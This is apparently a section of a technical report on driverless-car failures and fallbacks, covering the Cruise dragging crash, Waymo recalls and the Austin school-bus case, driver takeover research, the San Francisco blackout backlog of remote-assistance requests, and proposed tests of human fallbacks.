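In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi's fallback then caused further harm. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one of them heavily redacted.

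The taxi lost continuous track of the pedestrian two seconds before it hit her, but it detected that something was in the road and made an emergency stop. Like the lidar monitor, this check did not need to identify the object. The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the taxi sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

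The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath. A twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), one part of the software decided whether the taxi should pull over or stay put after a collision, based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Koopman says the classification depended on tracking data from just before the impact, when the taxi's own body largely hid the pedestrian from its lidar. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

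The choice of fallback therefore depended on the same incorrect assessment of the surroundings that had delayed the braking. An emergency stop requires little information, but pulling over safely requires correctly determining that the path is clear and that nobody is under the taxi. The published accounts don't give the software's confidence that the impact came from the side.

A side camera on the taxi showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. One front wheel spun because her body was resisting the taxi's movement. The software detected the wheel slip and stopped the taxi 8.8 seconds after the impact, without recognising that anyone was trapped. Without this check on its own motion, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

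### What the Cruise recall changed

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In its filing, Cruise stated that a taxi with the updated software would have stayed still after this collision, but didn't explain the new rule for choosing between the two responses. It described the defect as affecting collisions with pedestrians low on the ground. Koopman found that this pedestrian had been at least partly on the taxi's bonnet before the wheel ran over her, so the defect may affect more kinds of impact than Cruise described.

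Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Checking the correction through ordinary driving would be slow. By the earlier formula, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence to show, with 95% confidence, that the new rate is below the old one.

Koopman's broader criticism is of the manoeuvre's goal, the minimal risk condition. The definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and safety is explicitly outside the scope of the standard that contains the definition. A car that has stopped outside the traffic lane can therefore meet the definition even if it dragged someone on the way.

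He proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff. In this case they connected within five seconds, while the taxi was already pulling over. Waiting can block traffic, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded taxis. On a street with a 25 mph limit, a short blockage seems minor compared with moving a car over a person. The trade-off could be different on a freeway, where a stopped car may itself cause a collision.

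### Waymo's construction-zone recall

Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026 caused no reported injuries, but much less information about them is public. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which a driverless car passed ramp-closure signs and entered a planned construction zone. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

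Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles in June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

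Twelve of the thirteen events took place on just two dates, so they provide less evidence than twelve unrelated ones would.

### The November incidents and California's freeway ban

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports another closed-lane incident on 5 November, when three Waymo vehicles entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back. The Waymo car drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked it.

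On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the Route 101 incident had happened despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

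Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, three days before the last three incidents. At the end of November, the company was still working on a permanent fix.

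### Whether the Waymo cars registered doubt

None of these published accounts gives the cars' confidence values or describes a monitor raising an alarm. According to the June filing, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp closures. The filing attributes the Bay Area cars' behaviour to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. If a car recognised the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, its perception may have been correct and its decision wrong. Waymo left the form's separate field for the cause empty.

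The cars' behaviour doesn't show whether the software had high confidence that the lane was open or registered uncertainty but had no rule for acting on it, because a car would keep driving in either case. The June update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, so the new software could respond to at least some uncertain cases. The filing doesn't show whether the older software had a similar uncertainty signal, or what that signal would have indicated on 18 May.

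A monitor that checks only for collisions could miss these errors even with perfect sensors, because the space between two cones is free of obstacles and a car can pass a police vehicle without touching it. In Tsai and Hariri's simulations, a conventional monitor likewise missed every skipped checkpoint. An earlier Waymo recall involved similar errors, in which cars drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding collisions were fully functional at the time. The recalled software started with the release of 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the behaviour.

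The people who close a road know where the closure is, so their information could provide an independent trigger for the fallback. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary zone that automated vehicles may not enter. A car could compare its position with that zone even if its cameras missed every cone, much as Auto GCAS uses stored terrain data. This works only if officials draw the zone correctly and send it in time.

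### What incident records leave out

Incident records contain mostly failures. If a detector misses a pallet and the monitor stops the car in time, the passenger may notice only a hard stop, and no public record may result. Outsiders don't know how many dangerous errors the monitor caught, so they can't calculate its coverage.

They also don't know how often the cars encountered closed lanes. According to a California State Assembly document, Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state over a period starting in 2023, but the number of closures they encountered can't be calculated from mileage. The cars would have entered about 1% of closures if they encountered 1,000 during the period of the eleven autumn incidents, or about 0.01% if they encountered 100,000. Neither figure would be the monitor's miss rate, which counts only closures that the primary failed to handle.

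Overall crash figures don't show whether the monitor works. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a fleet could achieve that with a monitor that never works if the primary system rarely makes a dangerous error.

Incidents are also more likely to become known when people outside the company see them. A video of the car at the traffic break circulated widely, but a similar event on an empty road at night might have no outside witness.

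Companies hold most of the detailed evidence and decide much of what to release. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA, one and nine days after the crash, did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. In Tempe, Uber also supplied the software's data, but the NTSB could compare the software's record of the car's motion with data from Volvo's own control modules. The comparison supports the recorded speeds but cannot confirm the object labels, which only Uber's system recorded.

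### What the logs would need to contain

A company's logs could show whether a failure came from the trigger or the fallback. The most useful quantities are these:

| Logged quantity | Missing or late trigger | Bad fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's measurements and threshold | The danger never crossed the threshold, or crossed it too late | The danger crossed the threshold in time |
| Alarms, including any the software suppressed | No alarm, or one that came too late | An alarm in time |
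| Distance left at the alarm, and distance the fallback needed | Too little distance left | Enough distance left |
| Chosen manoeuvre and the data used to choose it | No manoeuvre, or a suitable one that started too late | A manoeuvre unsuited to the real situation |
| Commands that reached the brakes and steering | Only the primary's commands until it was too late | The fallback's commands, in time |

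A vehicle can respond both too late and in the wrong way. The Cruise taxi braked too late to avoid the pedestrian and then made a harmful manoeuvre. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency late and then suppressed the response. For the Waymo incidents, none of these quantities is public.

Investigators can tell whether an error was confident only if the log also includes the primary's confidence values at the time and any warning the software produced but did not act on. If the primary missed an object, the log must show that it reported nothing at that location, and investigators need the raw sensor data to confirm that the object was present.

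The company still could not tell from crash logs alone how often the handoff works. To find out, it would have to keep the same data for every alarm, including those that ended in an uneventful stop, and search ordinary drives for dangerous errors that raised no alarm.

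## Handing control or decisions to a person

Many automated vehicles rely on people when the software cannot handle a situation. A driver in the car may have to look up, understand the traffic, and take over the steering or braking. A remote assistant usually answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, while the software keeps control of the car. A driver can fail by reacting late or steering badly, whereas an assistant can reply promptly and still cause a dangerous manoeuvre by giving the wrong answer.

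Whether the person is a driver or a remote assistant, the car normally has to ask for help. When the learned component is confident but wrong, the car doesn't ask, so a driver has to notice the problem unaided and a remote assistant may never find out about it.

### How drivers respond to a warning

Most takeover experiments use a driving simulator. Volunteers let the car drive, often while doing something else, until it signals them to take over. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the volunteers lay in a seat reclined to 45 degrees. At the takeover request, the seat rose and a voice announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous after 25 seconds. At 30 seconds, an alarm sounded and the car came to a stop.

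Researchers usually measure the takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one collection of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 98 m in 2.72 seconds and more than 700 m in 19.79 seconds.

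Takeover times are also skewed, with some drivers taking far longer than average, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many. Results from real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, so it is risky to take a time limit straight from simulator studies.

Drivers need time to complete the recovery after their first input. Liang and colleagues found that studies recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds in total. Subtracting the takeover times left an average of 6 seconds for the manoeuvre, more than twice the 2.65 seconds that drivers took to begin it. One study tested margins of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below the study's chosen limit.

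Reaction time is also a poor measure of how well a driver takes over. Research cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7. If the warning comes very early, a driver who sees no danger may dismiss it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues counted 38 measures of takeover quality and found no accepted standard, which makes studies difficult to compare.

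Some takeover requests come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where their lane keeping failed. One requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who took 2.72 seconds to start steering would have done so more than two seconds after the car left the lane. UN Regulation 157's ten-second wait for a driver wouldn't help either, because it starts only when the car makes the request.

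### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the automation makes an error and gives no alert. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* compared driving with and without warnings in a simulator study of 72 people. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and up to 52% without one. The 52% figure comes from the worst condition, so the typical difference may be smaller.

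Hand position also affects how quickly drivers respond. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) studied a silent failure in a car that the driver had to supervise throughout. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. Everyone in the hands-on group acted before the car drifted across the lane boundary.

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how the response depends on the severity of the failure. Their simulated car drove around a bend and then began to steer slightly wrong, so that it drifted towards the edge of the road. If *F* is the time in seconds before the car would leave the road, drivers took over on average with

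0.33 + 0.36*F*

seconds remaining. When the car would have left the road after 4.7 seconds, they took over after about 2.7 seconds, with 2 seconds to spare. Each additional second before the car would leave the road added only 0.36 seconds to this margin, because drivers reacted more slowly to a gentler drift.

Listening for target letters in a stream of speech reduced the margin by about 0.1 seconds and made the first steering correction about 12% weaker. Responses varied more within individual drivers than between them, with within-driver variation making up 61% of the total, so selecting the best drivers would remove only part of the problem.

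The drivers left the road in just 0.25% of the trials, but every trial lasted 15 seconds and contained a steering error, so they had good reason to pay attention. A driver who has supervised a reliable car for months may be looking at a phone, as the operator in Tempe was. Mole and colleagues used their model to predict high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures outside the laboratory.

TU Dresden (2022) describes test drives designed to make the failure less expected. Volunteers completed several uneventful laps of a circuit before the car, without warning, drove over a stop line, drifted into the opposite lane or swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. Another group received a warning when nothing was wrong.

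### Showing drivers what the car has detected

A display can make a confident error visible by showing drivers what the software has detected. If the windscreen display draws a box around every detected object, an alert driver could notice that the pallet has no box.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Each driver met six silent failures, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car and a construction zone straight ahead. Some drivers saw boxes around detected objects, others saw the car's planned path, and others saw both or neither. During a failure, the display left out the box around the hazard, showed a path that ran into the hazard, or did both.

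Drivers failed to take over in 32 of 218 events, or about 15%. In the statistical model, the odds of a takeover at night were about a fifteenth of the daytime odds. For example, if drivers took over in 97% of daytime events, they would take over in about 68% of night-time events. The odds of a takeover were about nine times as high when the hazard was visible from the start as when it was initially hidden.

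The boxes improved the drivers' reported awareness of the situation. Displaying the planned path raised their trust in the car but did not clearly improve their awareness, which is worrying when the path leads into a hazard. Neither display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, although drivers with better awareness took over more often. The displays may therefore help indirectly, but the study was too small to show how much.

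The success rate may also be too high. Drivers had already practised on a silent failure. The simulator also paused as soon as they steered or braked, then skipped the rest of the event if the takeover was successful. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 17 m in that time, less than the 18.75 m it needs to stop in the earlier braking example, so some of the takeovers counted as successes might have ended in a crash.

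### When the driver and the automation disagree

A driver who notices the error still has to overcome the automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated car that overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them. The drivers knew such errors could occur, and they could correct them only by steering.

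In one version, the driver and the automation turned the same wheel, so the driver could feel the automation pushing back. The more their steering forces conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood their intentions. Several complained that the automation resisted them.

In the other version, even light pressure on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation began to take it back once the driver had relaxed for more than one second. This has the same problem as automatic return after an emergency stop, because the automation may still be wrong. A driver who relaxes before passing the motorcyclist could feel the wheel turn back towards the danger. George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of both methods and treat their results as preliminary. Even so, a test of any production system should check whether the automation can take back control while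 it is still wrong.

### What remote assistants do

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people to answer the cars' questions remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's assistants don't watch the cars continuously. They respond to requests from the driving software, which can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. The Verge quotes the company as saying that an exchange "typically" lasts "only seconds".

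Companies differ in how far remote staff can go beyond advising a car to controlling it. According to Interaksyon, one specialised Waymo team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. None of the seven would disclose how often its cars need help, so outsiders can't calculate how often remote staff make mistakes.

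All seven companies told the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car had already followed some.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

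Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

The request for help worked, because the software identified a situation in which to ask, the question reached a person, and the answer arrived while the car was safely stopped. The failure came when the person's wrong answer overrode this correct stop and caused the car to resume driving.

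The assistant's plain "No" was also a confident error, since it gave no sign of doubt. It was ambiguous too, because it could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't cover what the assistant saw or how the software weighed the answer against its own sensor data.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. The case disproves the claim that software always rejects bad advice, though one example can't show how often software accepts it. A safer rule would treat the two possible mistakes differently, because waiting for a bus whose signals are off delays traffic briefly, while passing a bus that is loading children could kill one of them. The software could require a second opinion before acting on advice to move, or wait until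 the car's own cameras showed that the stop arms had folded.

### Other school bus incidents

The other reported bus passings may have different causes. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped and then drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off, but does not mention a remote assistant. In December 2025, Waymo said that a software issue had contributed to cars stopping for a bus and then proceeding, The Star reported. That issue led to the recall described earlier.

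According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry will also look for the causes of these later incidents.

Counting how often cars passed school buses doesn't distinguish software errors from human ones. An update that keeps the car from setting off by itself might not address wrong answers from an assistant, and better training for assistants wouldn't help if the car never asks them. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how anyone can trust a company's statement that a problem is fixed after what he counts as two failed fixes. He also points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

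### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

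The waiting cars made the traffic worse. Fortune describes some that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled. Fortune put the company's fleet in the city at hundreds, so SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

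The cars in the queue had asked for help, so they were not making confident errors. If many would have crossed correctly without an answer, their requests were in effect false alarms. Each request took up an assistant's time and made other cars wait longer, including any that needed help.

### How a backlog builds up

A service that works for one car can fail for many. Suppose 20 assistants serve 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together, the assistants can give 40 answers a minute. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Waymo's actual workload.

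| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between one car's requests | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Requests per minute if all cars are moving | 17 | 100 |
| Answers per minute, at most | 40 | 40 |
| Average wait for an assistant | Almost none | 14.5 minutes |
| Cars waiting in the queue | Almost none | 580 |

If requests arrive at random, fewer than one in 1,000 would have to wait on an ordinary day. During the blackout, the queue grows by 60 cars a minute at first, then more slowly because waiting cars send no new requests. After ten minutes, about 380 cars are standing still.

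The queue stops growing when only 400 cars are moving. They send 400/10 = 40 requests a minute, as many as the assistants can answer. Of the other 600 cars, 20 are receiving an answer and 580 are waiting. At 40 answers a minute, a car that joins the queue waits 580/40 = 14.5 minutes before an assistant starts to answer, and the answer takes half a minute.

A test with one car on an ordinary day would find nothing wrong, because the car would get its answer in 30 seconds. The test would miss that a blackout makes all the cars ask for help at once. The failures of the human fallback are then correlated, like those of two sensors that both fail in fog.

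More staff would help, but the company would need at least 50 assistants on duty to keep up with 100 requests a minute. Reducing the number of requests could work better. If each car asked only once every 30 minutes, the original 20 assistants could keep up. A stopped car can also block others, which may then ask for help themselves. The calculation leaves out this effect, which makes real backlogs worse.

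### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. It introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about power outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by SFCTA, the company apologised and described a new system for prioritising problems.

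Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered several explanations before Waymo published its own. The cars might have lost their wireless connections or rejected every suggestion, or the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account fits the last explanation best. Smith also objects to treating a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help as fully able to handle its own failures. If a human driver wouldn't stop there, he says, the car arguably still depends on a person and belongs in a lower category of automation.

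These accounts are largely compatible. Waymo explains why the answers were late, but not why it kept the service running while the backlog grew. Its critics have a strong case here, because a company can measure its own queue and set a limit in advance. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars, although it can be roughly calculated for the whole fleet from the company's February figures. Waymo also wouldn't disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

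Waymo's main fix also has a drawback. A car that asks for confirmation less often puts less strain on the assistants, but it relies more on its own decisions. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions. A car that mistook one of these for an ordinary four-way stop might previously have asked for confirmation, but after the fix it might drive on without asking.

Flooding, like a power cut, can affect many cars at once. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that the company paused its service there in November 2026 because several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. The reported cause was the flooding rather than a backlog of requests, but many cars needing rescue at once strain support staff in either case.

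### Testing the human fallback

Watching a skilled person answer a clear question tests only the easiest case. The experiments and the two Waymo incidents suggest five kinds of fault to inject:

| Fault | What the tester does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Tells a correctly stopped car to proceed | Whether the car moves, and what evidence it overrides |
| Delay | Holds back the answer while the scene changes | Whether the car acts on outdated advice |
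| Lost connection | Cuts the link before, during or after the exchange | Where the car stops and whether it blocks traffic |
| Simultaneous requests | Sends requests from a whole simulated fleet | Longest wait, stopped cars and when service is suspended |
| Error without a request | Removes a hazard from the primary's output | Whether anyone notices in time |

For the first test, a tester could park a bus with flashing lights on a closed track and have the assistant answer "No". The assistants' error rate needs a separate test. A company could mix staged requests with known answers into ordinary shifts, using recorded scenes so that no real car acts on a mistake. By the earlier formula, 299 correct answers in a row would show with 95% confidence that the assistants are wrong less than 1% of the time. An error rate near 1% would still be far too high for a large fleet. If each of Waymo's more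 than 400,000 weekly rides led to one request, even one wrong answer in 10,000 would mean over 40 wrong answers a week.

An assistant's answers also depend on the quality of the images. If the assistant sees only images from the car's own cameras, glare can mislead both the assistant and the software. Staged requests should therefore include poor images, and testers should count "I can't tell" as correct when the images are too poor to judge.

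The delay test has to include the time the assistant takes to decide as well as the network delay. Waymo gives a typical one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m during a network round trip to an overseas centre, and 75 m if the assistant takes five seconds to decide. A correct answer can also become wrong before the car acts on it, for example if a bus extends its stop arms, so the car has to check the scene again before it moves.

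Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that a car without a timely connection is often designed to try to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. The test should include roads with nowhere to pull over. It should also disconnect many cars at once, because a disaster that fills the queue may also knock out the mobile network.

Testers can run a load test without a thousand real cars by sending simulated requests to real assistants, including the extra requests that blocked cars would generate, and increasing the rate until answers become late. The test would show how many simultaneous requests the service can handle and whether managers suspend it before the queue becomes unmanageable.

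Errors that come without a request to take over are the hardest to test with drivers, because a volunteer who has just experienced one will be watching for the next. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of drivers would fail to respond, a tester would need 299 volunteers who all take over successfully the first time they experience such an error, preferably after weeks of uneventful driving.

Testing a handoff to a remote assistant can be much shorter. If testers delete the pallet from the detector's output and the car sends no request, the assistant won't know to help, however skilled they are or well staffed the service is. A person could help only after an independent monitor had stopped the car.
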